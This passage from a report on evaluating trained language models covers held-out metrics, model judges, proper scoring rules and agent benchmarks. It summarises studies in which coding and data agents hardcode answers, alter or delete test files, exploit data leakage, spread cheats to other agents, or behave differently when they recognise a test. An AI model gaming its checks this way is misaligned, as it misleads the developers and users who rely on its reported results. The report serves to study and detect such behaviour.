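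No model's weights changed in these runs. The agents revised their methods in response to the visible score, which creates the same kind of selection pressure as training, but much weaker. The percentages also count only complete reversals, so they leave out a run that kept a tenth of its visible gain but may include a run whose tiny gain reversed by chance. The project's leaderboard averages the visible and hidden scores, so a gain that exists only on the visible evaluation still counts for half.

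### A different instrument

For open-ended text, the second metric has to be another judge. Two projects from 2026 rescored their trained models this way and got different results.

In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at LinkedIn to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. A good query captures the person's transferable qualifications without copying details such as an employer's name. During training, Qwen3-8B scored each query against a rubric with five criteria. For the final test, the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from another family, and added a sixth criterion that penalised overgeneralising and refusing to name a role when the profile made one clear. Both judges' average scores run from −1 to 1.

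| Training method | Gain according to the training judge | Gain according to the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a check for copying | +0.265 | +0.111 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.242 | +0.107 |
| RLOO | +0.243 | +0.093 |
| PPO | +0.107 | +0.017 |
| GRPO alone | +0.092 | −0.036 |

REINFORCE++ and RLOO are related to GRPO but compare each reward with a different average. The best model's gain was 2.4 times as large when scored by the training judge as when scored by the independent judge, which Liu and colleagues describe as inflation by the training judge.

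That ratio probably exaggerates the problem. The starting model scored 0.282 with the training judge and 0.595 with the independent one, so it had much less room to improve on the independent judge's scale. The gains were 37% and 27% of the distance to a perfect score, respectively, a ratio of about 1.4. The high starting score with the independent judge also shows that a longer list of criteria doesn't guarantee lower scores when a different model applies it.

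Room to improve cannot explain the last row of the table, where the training judge's score rose with GRPO alone but the independent judge's score fell. The decline is small, since Liu and colleagues treat differences within 0.03 as ties, but a developer with only the training judge would have counted this run as a success.

The two judges differ in both rubric and model family, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues say that the Llama judge behaved similarly with the original rubric, but they publish no figures for this. They also scored about 50,000 profiles with the training judge and only 1,000 of them with the independent one. They report no human ratings or data on whether the queries found suitable jobs, so the independent judge may have been the less accurate of the two.

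In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts at the investment company Vanguard graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, which the researchers turned into a rubric. The reward combined a model judge's rubric score with a measure of whether the search found the answer.

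As a check on the result, a second model answered each question from the retrieved documents, and two judges from other model families rated the answers from 1 to 10 without the rubric. This design is strong because the judges never scored the rewritten question itself. Wording that scored well with the rubric judge could raise these ratings only if it led to better documents and a better answer.

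The researchers compared models trained with the rubric against a model trained on the search measure alone. They tried three weights for the rubric and two settings for the number of retrieved documents, and both judges scored the rubric-trained models higher in all six comparisons. The gains were small: with three documents and the best rubric-trained models, the average score rose from 0.637 to 0.648 with one judge and from 0.850 to 0.864 with the other, where 1 is perfect.

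Bansal and colleagues say that the two judges disagreed on about 12% of items and take this as a sign that they scored independently. But the paper defines this figure as the average standard deviation between the two judges' scores for a question. One judge's average was about 0.21 higher than the other's, and a constant difference of that size would give a standard deviation of 0.11 even if the judges ranked every answer identically. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the judges share errors. The stronger evidence is that the judges saw a different output from the one the reward had scored.

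The rubric's benefit held up on the independent check, but the comparison leaves out the rubric judge's own scores before and after training, so the size of the benefit relative to the gain in training score is unknown. A developer needs both gains to estimate overfitting, since the independent gain alone only confirms that some improvement is real.

### When the held-out metric misleads

A strict metric sometimes rejects answers whose only fault is unusual presentation. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* describes this happening on short Python tasks from MBPP. The tests called each function by a particular name, but the prompts never stated it. With 128 attempts per problem, an untrained Qwen model passed the tests on 12.5% of the problems. After the experimenter added the function name to each prompt, the model passed on 79.4%. A Llama model went from 16.7% to 81.7%.

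Before that correction, a model judge had accepted far more of the programs than the tests did. Most of the gap came from the missing names, although an earlier version of the paper concluded that the judge was too generous. Reinforcement learning on these tests could have produced a large gain just by teaching the model to guess the expected names, and the strict metric would have counted that gain as better programming.

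A metric also stops being held out once the developer uses it to choose which model to keep. A developer who trains on F1 but publishes the checkpoint with the best exact-match score has selected for errors in how exact match scores answers.

Choosing the best checkpoint can raise a score by as much as the improvements that papers report. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared each run's best checkpoint with its checkpoint at a fixed point in training. Choosing the best one added 1.98 points on average for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. The paper notes that most research in this area doesn't report how checkpoints were chosen. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that measuring a checkpoint's gain on the same questions used to select it can overstate that gain. Even with separate questions, it was unclear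 whether selection beat keeping the last checkpoint. That work involved supervised training, but the statistical problem is the same.

Separate questions solve only part of this problem. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six checkpoints on 150 development examples and chose one before using the 945 final test examples, so the test examples did not influence the choice. But if the same metrics are used to choose the checkpoint and report the final result, any quirk in them can affect both. *PragReST* (2026) avoids this by choosing its checkpoint with the training reward, on newly generated questions that are not in the training data. The training reward is already compromised as an independent measure, so using it again for selection does no further harm, and the test benchmarks play no part in the choice.

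The same loss of independence happens more slowly across projects. If a team changes its reward every time the held-out score is disappointing, its choices gradually turn the held-out metric into a training signal. The team then needs to replace the metric, or at least add another check that it uses only once.

### A reporting procedure fixed before training

With two metrics, several checkpoints and more than one way of generating answers, a developer can usually find a combination that favours the new model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's account of post-training experiments, calls choosing a metric after seeing the results "a reward hack on yourself". In one of its comparisons, the winner depends on the metric. A method called COMBO won on validation accuracy at step 40, while another called GSPO won by about 67% on the highest reward reached over the full 100 steps.

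The remedy is to set the reporting rules before the run starts. The procedure below combines recommendations from several of these projects with the requirements of the two-metric comparison.

1. **State the claim and choose both metrics.** Name the shared formula and the held-out metric, and list the errors that each is likely to make. If the same exploit would raise both, choose another held-out metric.
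2. **Test the metrics on the starting model.** Score the same saved outputs with both, read a sample of the disagreements, and include some outputs known to be wrong. The code scorer in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* had passed programs without running their tests, a fault that such controls can reveal. Record each metric's starting score, because a model that already scores 96% can gain at most 4 points.
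3. **Fix the training budget, the number of seeds, the method of generating answers and the checkpoint rule.** Keep the last checkpoint, or select one with the shared formula on questions reserved for that purpose.
4. **Decide how large a gap would matter, and use enough questions to detect it.** The calculation for *D* gives a rough guide for a single run. Differences between seeds add further uncertainty that more questions can't remove.
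5. **Lock the plan.** *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) stores its complete scoring rules under version control before collecting any data, so that any later change is visible.
6. **After training, apply both metrics to the same outputs.** Report the starting score, final score and gain on every metric for every method and seed. Read a random sample of the outputs that only one metric accepts, and report how many are actually wrong.
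7. **Leave the original plan in place if it turns out to contain a mistake.** Publish the planned result, then the corrected one, with an explanation of what changed and when.

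## When training on the test metric does no harm

If a formula accepts every good output and no bad one, a policy can raise its score only by producing better outputs. Any other reward would train it less directly.

When a formula accepts only correct outputs, the final score doesn't overstate how often the model is right. But if the formula also rejects some correct outputs, it can exaggerate an improvement, much as the tag rule did.

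### Five scorers for the same answers

Mathematics problems with a definite answer come close to this ideal. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such problems with GRPO, using a different reward in each run. Three rewards compared the final answer with the reference, one as text, one as a number with a small tolerance, and one as an algebraic expression. The other two were yes-or-no verdicts from model judges with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters.

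Each trained model then wrote 32 answers to each of 1,819 test problems, and all five scorers graded the same answers. A problem counted as solved if the scorer accepted at least one of the 32 (Pass@32). The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points.

| Reward in training | Exact match | Numerical tolerance | Algebraic equality | 72B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
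| Exact match | 33.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| Numerical tolerance | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Algebraic equality | 29.7 | 29.6 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| 72B judge | 32.9 | 32.8 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| 7B judge | 32.9 | 32.7 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 33.0 |

In the captioning experiment, the model trained on each metric scored highest on that metric. Here, this was true only for exact match, by a margin of 0.1 points. Across the seven trained models, including two more exact-match runs, the gains ranged from 28 to 33 points, and the five scorers differed by at most 1.1 points on any one model. The random seed made a larger difference, with the three exact-match runs gaining 33.0, 29.3 and 29.0 points by exact match.

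So there is no sign of a metric-specific gain, but some of the 30 points may not reflect new mathematical skill. The scorers gave the untrained model only 61% to 65%, surprisingly low for 32 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, got 95% from the larger judge in the same project. Something in the set-up, such as the prompt or a length limit, may have kept the Qwen model from giving answers it could already work out. If training fixed that problem, the scorers would still agree on the gain, because more answers would be correct.

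Fetanat also trained models to write code, but those results were inconclusive. On 421 short Python problems, the untrained model scored 96.0% with one judge and 95.5% with the other, leaving little room for improvement. Three judge-trained models scored 0.24 to 1.43 points higher, a gain of one to six problems. Two of these models differed only in their random seed. Both gained 0.71 points under the larger judge, but under the smaller one they gained 0.48 and 1.43. Fetanat had not saved the verdicts on individual problems, so nobody can calculate how uncertain these differences are.

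Running the programs should have given a clearer answer, but Fetanat found four faults in the test harness, each of which could only turn a failure into a pass. The harness never called the test function for one benchmark, and it stored the tests for another without running them. The analysis counted a program that passed more than half its tests as a full pass. A program could also pass by returning an object that compared equal to anything.

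The same harness had supplied the reward for three other models, so its errors would have affected both their training reward and their test score. Fetanat dropped these models and withheld the affected test results. The formula "passes the tests" was reasonable, but the harness's code did not implement it.

A judge score above 95% can also hide a lot of bad code. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, generated new answers from two of the trained models. For unknown reasons, 63% of one model's answers and 67% of the other's were not valid Python, compared with 0.4% in the original run. Most of the invalid answers had a stray closing bracket. Yet for the model trained with the larger judge, Pass@32 under that judge fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%, and the judge approved 61% of the model's invalid programs.

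Pass@32 makes this kind of damage hard to see. Suppose a judge wrongly approved one bad program in ten, independently each time. A model that wrote only bad programs would still get at least one approval in 32 attempts 97% of the time. The cause of the damage is unknown, so the episode is not evidence that the judge's reward produced it.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Token F1 rewards a model for naming both Vienna and Prague when it is unsure which is correct. A developer can remove that incentive by asking the model for one answer and the probability that it is right, then scoring the probability with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

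The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *a* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (*q* − *a*)². If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the squared term is zero only when *q* = *p*. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 for saying 0.6, 0.25 for saying 0.5, and 0.40 for claiming certainty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the same result to train agents to predict whether they will complete a task.

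Used alone, however, the Brier score has a serious flaw as a reward. A model that gives a nonsense answer and states a probability of 0 pays no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a point for a correct answer:

$$R = a-(q-a)^2.$$

When the model states its true confidence, so that *q* = *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². Answering "Vienna" at 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, "Prague" at 40% gives 0.16, and nonsense gives 0. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

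Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. They did this twice, once on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with some of the necessary passages removed, and once on mathematics problems. The table shows results on the same kinds of task. To compute calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.50 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

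| Task and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier penalty | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. The last column is the more independent check, because the Brier penalty was part of the reward. A model that gave 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier penalty of 0.24, close to the trained model's 0.21. But it would score 0.50 in the last column. The trained model scored 0.69, so it had learned to some extent which of its answers were more likely to be wrong.

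The comparison somewhat favours the new reward, since the other models had never been trained to state a confidence. But asking the HotpotQA model to first analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, so training with the prompt is unlikely to explain the difference. On six other datasets, the model trained with the Brier term still had a calibration error of 0.21.

Damani and colleagues also took a model trained for correctness and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its calibration error and Brier penalty were both 0.00, the best possible score.

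The balance between the reward for correctness and the Brier penalty also matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, multiplied the penalty by a weight *k*. An honest answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. With *k* = 2 this is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so on hard questions a model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. They proved that a correct answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with almost no confidence. The correct answer earns 1 − *k* and the wrong one earns 0, so *k* can't be more than 1.

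Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model mostly agreed. On a version of HotpotQA with missing passages, accuracy on hard questions was 21.0% with the correctness reward, 20.3% with *k* = 1 and 9.6% with *k* = 2. Using *k* = 2 reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but did little damage on another, even on hard questions that the model got right only about a third of the time. A policy may therefore not learn to fail deliberately even when the reward gives it an incentive to.

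A proper scoring rule also helps only if training optimizes the expected reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict chance events under a proper logarithmic rule. GRPO made them highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO left them well calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out this step.

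The probability also refers to whatever the checker measures. In the HotpotQA experiment, the model learned to predict whether exact match would accept its answer. If a checker often accepted wrong answers, the same reward would teach the model to be confident in those answers.

### A judge that did not contradict F1

Token F1 doesn't always cause visible harm, despite the incentive to hedge. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about past conversations from a set of retrieved notes. The reward was token F1 plus a small bonus for correct format, and F1 was also the main test score. As a separate check, Claude 3 Haiku rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers trained three versions on different sets of questions from two benchmarks:

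| Training questions | LoCoMo F1 | LoCoMo rating | LongMemEval F1 | LongMemEval rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 3.27 | 0.141 | 3.39 |
| 152 from LoCoMo | 0.123 | 3.27 | 0.147 | 3.30 |
| 212 from both | 0.131 | 3.22 | 0.155 | 3.36 |
| 60 from LongMemEval | 0.120 | 3.30 | 0.151 | 3.39 |

He and colleagues conclude that training did not make the answers noticeably worse and that the judge revealed no effect that F1 had missed. That is a fair reading, but the judge didn't confirm the F1 gains either. The model with the highest F1 on both benchmarks got slightly lower ratings than the untrained one. (Even its lead on LoCoMo is uncertain, because the paper's scores by question type average to 0.120 for this model and 0.131 for the one trained on LoCoMo alone.)

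The F1 gains are so small that shorter answers alone could explain them. When the reference was "Spotify", one trained model gave a correct 14-word answer, which has an F1 of 0.13. Cutting one word would have raised that by 0.01, about as much as the best model's average gain. The judge gave this answer full marks, but it also gave 4 out of 5 to an answer that said only that the size of the user's television was unknown. Neither F1 nor the judge's score is precise enough to show whether the agents improved.

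### Right answers reached by shortcut

All of Fetanat's mathematics scorers had the reference answer, and none checked whether the model had derived its answer properly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined the working in 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers where the model guessed, searched or relied on recall instead of carrying out the step the problem was meant to test, and did not establish the result in some other way.

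The share of correct answers that fit this description ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, correct or not, the share that used shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

A panel of up to three language models made these judgements, and no model judged its own work. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them on about 75%. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel flagged slightly fewer solutions than the experts did. The figure for a model that rarely takes shortcuts is less certain to be a lower bound, because more of its solutions are sound and the panel has more chances to flag one wrongly.

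Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the score is supposed to measure. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model avoided the number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer is correct, and the shortcut does no harm to someone who just wants the primes.

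Another model, asked to identify a thallium salt, recalled thallium sulphate and checked that its metal content fitted the data, but never checked the other candidates. Its answer was correct, but the same method could easily produce a wrong answer elsewhere.

The researchers also tried prompts that forbade shortcuts and let the models decline to answer. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 came from shortcut answers and 3.4 from sound ones. Many of the shortcuts had evidently replaced derivations the models couldn't complete, but the prompt also prevented some sound answers.

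These results describe how finished models behave. Ren and colleagues conjecture, "without claiming causality", that reinforcement learning on final answers causes this behavior. This is plausible because guessing and checking sometimes earns the reward, giving up never does, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a derivation. But they did not train any models, so they could not compare one trained on final answers with one trained differently.

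The trend across model versions doesn't settle the question either. The rate of shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In Anthropic's Claude Opus series, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the next version. The audit has no data on how the rewards changed between versions.

### Conditions for safe sharing

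A developer can reasonably use the same formula for training and testing under these conditions:

- The formula checks everything the developer claims to have improved. A final-answer score can support a claim about correct answers, but not one about sound derivations.
- Wrong outputs that pass are rare among the trained model's outputs, not just the starting model's. The shared score can't confirm this, so it takes a held-out metric or a person who reads a sample of the accepted outputs.
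- No hedge, guess or deliberate failure has a higher expected score than the behaviour the developer wants. For simple formulas such as the Brier score, developers can check this on paper.
- The training algorithm follows the expected score. GRPO's usual normalisation can break this condition when the reward depends on stated probabilities.
- The scoring code works as described and rejects outputs known to be wrong.
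- The starting score leaves room for a gain larger than the differences between random seeds, and the prompt or length limit does not hold the starting model back.

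## Agents that can see or infer how they are scored

An agent can fit its work to the score within a single task, without any training on the metric. A coding agent typically writes a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. If the same tests decide its final score, the agent is using the metric to choose among its own attempts, much as best-of-*n* sampling does. An agent that can't run the tests may still guess how its work will be scored. Either way, the score can rise more than the quality of the work.

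In the notation for metric interference, training on a metric *M* puts it into the weights *θ*. Here it enters through what the agent sees or infers during the task:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x,\mathcal{M};\theta), r)$$

The two routes call for different remedies. An agent can't fit its program to tests it can't run or predict, but hiding the tests doesn't remove a quirk learned in training. A better training reward may make an agent less inclined to take shortcuts, but it doesn't make the tests in the next task more complete.

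Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that this behaviour "emerges spontaneously in frontier models without overfitting". Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain it either. In its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR describes agents that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users did not want this. Training may still contribute. The US standards agency NIST notes that models under evaluation may have had chances to learn such strategies earlier.

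### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on 30 programming projects, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Each project has a written specification and two test suites. The agent works against the visible suite, which checks one feature at a time. The held-out suite combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification says that people will use the features together, and a reference program passes both suites. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

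$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

They tested two commercial agents, Codex and Claude Code, and ran several other models in an open-source agent called OpenCode. Visible scores were close to the maximum for strong and weak models alike, so these scores were a poor guide to which programs worked. Held-out scores varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, but every model had some gap. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on held-out tests than on visible ones across the three search procedures used to guide its attempts.

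Longer projects had larger gaps. When the reference program had under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though the fit was loose (*R*² = 0.21).

Thinner testing probably explains part of this trend. The long projects have nine times as much code as the short ones but about the same number of visible tests:

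| Length of reference program | Projects | Average lines | Visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates the program's quality. Zhao and colleagues also treat every positive gap as gaming, but it is a poor measure of how often agents cheat. Some cases are clearly gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But a programmer who builds each feature honestly and makes mistakes in connecting them would also pass the visible suite and fail the held-out one. Weaker models presumably make more such mistakes, so their larger gaps don't prove that they cheat more.

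The typical gap between the visible and held-out scores stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The worst gaps often grew as well. This is the experiment's clearest sign of fitting within a task, because the agent kept revising the same program against the same tests. The program may still have improved as the gap grew, with the held-out score rising more slowly than the visible one.

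### Held-out tests and model judges as detectors

*SpecBench* uses a single measurement, the gap, as a proxy for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released in November 2025) checked how well such a measurement identifies cheats. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that runs them, and the agents could read or change any file. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them afterwards. They counted a solution as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one.

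They also had language models judge the final code and used a program to detect changes to the test files. People reviewed the solutions that any of these methods flagged. The table shows the combined results for Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on 145 problems with sound tests, with the published percentages converted to counts.

| Final classification | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed visible tests |
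|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in, or tests altered | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule of thumb that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Test files deleted | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |

The held-out tests flagged the nine solutions in the middle column. Two were clear cheats, three were rules of thumb, and four were legitimate programs that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. The tests missed three of the five clear cheats. In two of these, Claude Code wrote in answers for only some of the tests and failed others, so the solution passed too few tests to look suspicious. In the third, Gemini CLI altered the test script, but its program was correct anyway.

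Three rules of thumb passed every test, visible and held-out. The held-out tests were a random sample of the original ones, so they had the same gaps in coverage. *SpecBench* reduces this problem by using a different kind of test for its held-out set, but those tests are harder, and more of the programs that don't game the tests fail them.

The model judges did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet matched the human verdicts, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases and raised one false alarm. But these results rest on only 12 confirmed cases. People also did not read every unflagged solution, so a cheat that all the detectors missed would count as an honest solution, not as a judge's error. The judges were given only the problem and the final code, which would not reveal an altered test script.

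Checking for changed files also produced false alarms. Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but not of how often they use others.

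Nine further problems in *EvilGenie* had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers. On these, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the agents hardcoded answers far more often here than on problems with sound tests. When an honest solution can't pass, fitting the code to the tests may be the only way to get a full score.

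### Telling agents not to take the shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in the data. An agent builds a model to predict a value from a table of numbers and can check its score on a public test set as often as it likes. In two of the three tasks, the public set overlaps with the training data, so looking up a related record scores higher on it than learning the general pattern does. A held-out set doesn't have this overlap. In the third task, the labels are random, and an honest agent should report that it can't predict them.

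Seven agents ran every task with and without a rule against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two model judges decided whether each final solution relied on such a shortcut. The table gives the average share of runs that they classed as cheating.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
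| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rate across both conditions was 57.1%. The rule lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5), and GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of that reduction. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs.

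The first column can be read charitably, since the instructions asked for the best public score and stated no rule against using related training records. The second column is stronger evidence of a problem because those agents had read a warning against that kind of solution. Many also seem to have known what they were doing. Another model judge read the runs that both judges had classed as cheating, and for six of the seven agents it found signs of awareness in at least 88% of those runs.

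The held-out scores fit the judges' verdicts. In the two overlap tasks, the median increase in error from the public to the held-out set was 1.005 for runs classed as cheating and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen both scores, so this agreement does not independently confirm their verdicts. The size of the gap matters because 72% of the runs classed as honest also did slightly worse on the held-out set, and a rule that flagged any decline would have flagged them too.

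A stricter warning had a larger effect in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 security exercises with three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and counting only honest solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under it.

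The two experiments differ in their tasks as well as their warnings, so they don't show which part of the harsh prompt worked. It may have been the threat of failure, which changes what an agent expects the grader to reward. A model that pursues only its score would then cheat less as long as it believed the threat.

Agents can become more likely to cheat after seeing another agent's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again or for the first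 time, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Because the experiments varied what the agents saw, these differences are direct evidence that a task's contents can change how an agent treats its score without further training.

Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Developers who let agents share their attempts may therefore need to deny credit for a cheat and also remove it from the shared record.

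### Measuring reward-seeking

An agent that can't see the tests can still act on its beliefs about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's aims.

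The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task, without mentioning either preference in the prompt.
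4. They compared how often each copy chose each behaviour. A shift towards the grader's supposed preference indicates reward-seeking, and a shift towards the leadership's indicates the reverse.

The method changes the weights only to give the model a belief. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested.

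Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and then can finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
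|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Its 87% rate when it believed that finishing was rewarded was close to its rate before it had read any documents. In a broader set of 14 coding evaluations, the documents were about harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Sensitivity to the grader's preferences rose on average during training, while sensitivity in comparisons between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have raised both.

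This is good evidence that capability training raised reward-seeking in this run, but it covers only one run, and the increase varied between evaluations. The tested versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have increased the model's reasoning about honesty in general, since both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises.

A second test used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The planted beliefs shifted the ordinary model's behaviour towards the grader by 33 points on average, compared with 86 points for a copy that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. This result links the two routes, because training on exploitable rewards made a model more inclined to work out what the next grader would reward.

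Keeping a metric out of training prevents the weights from adapting to it directly, but the metric is a less reliable check if the model can still predict it, as it may. Suppose the held-out metric is a model judge that favours confident, well-organised answers, and the policy predicts this. The policy can then raise both its training and held-out scores by exploiting the same scoring errors, which shrinks the gap that should warn the developer.

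Predicting a metric is harmful only when the metric has errors that the model can foresee. Random inputs, for example, are harder to predict than the preferences of a familiar judge.

Tests of reward-seeking can also be unreliable when models recognise them. When Højmark and colleagues showed models an explicit conflict between a grader and a user, some models, including GPT-5.5, recognised the test and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that. This choice looks right in the results, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do if it thought nobody was checking.

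### The December 2026 figures

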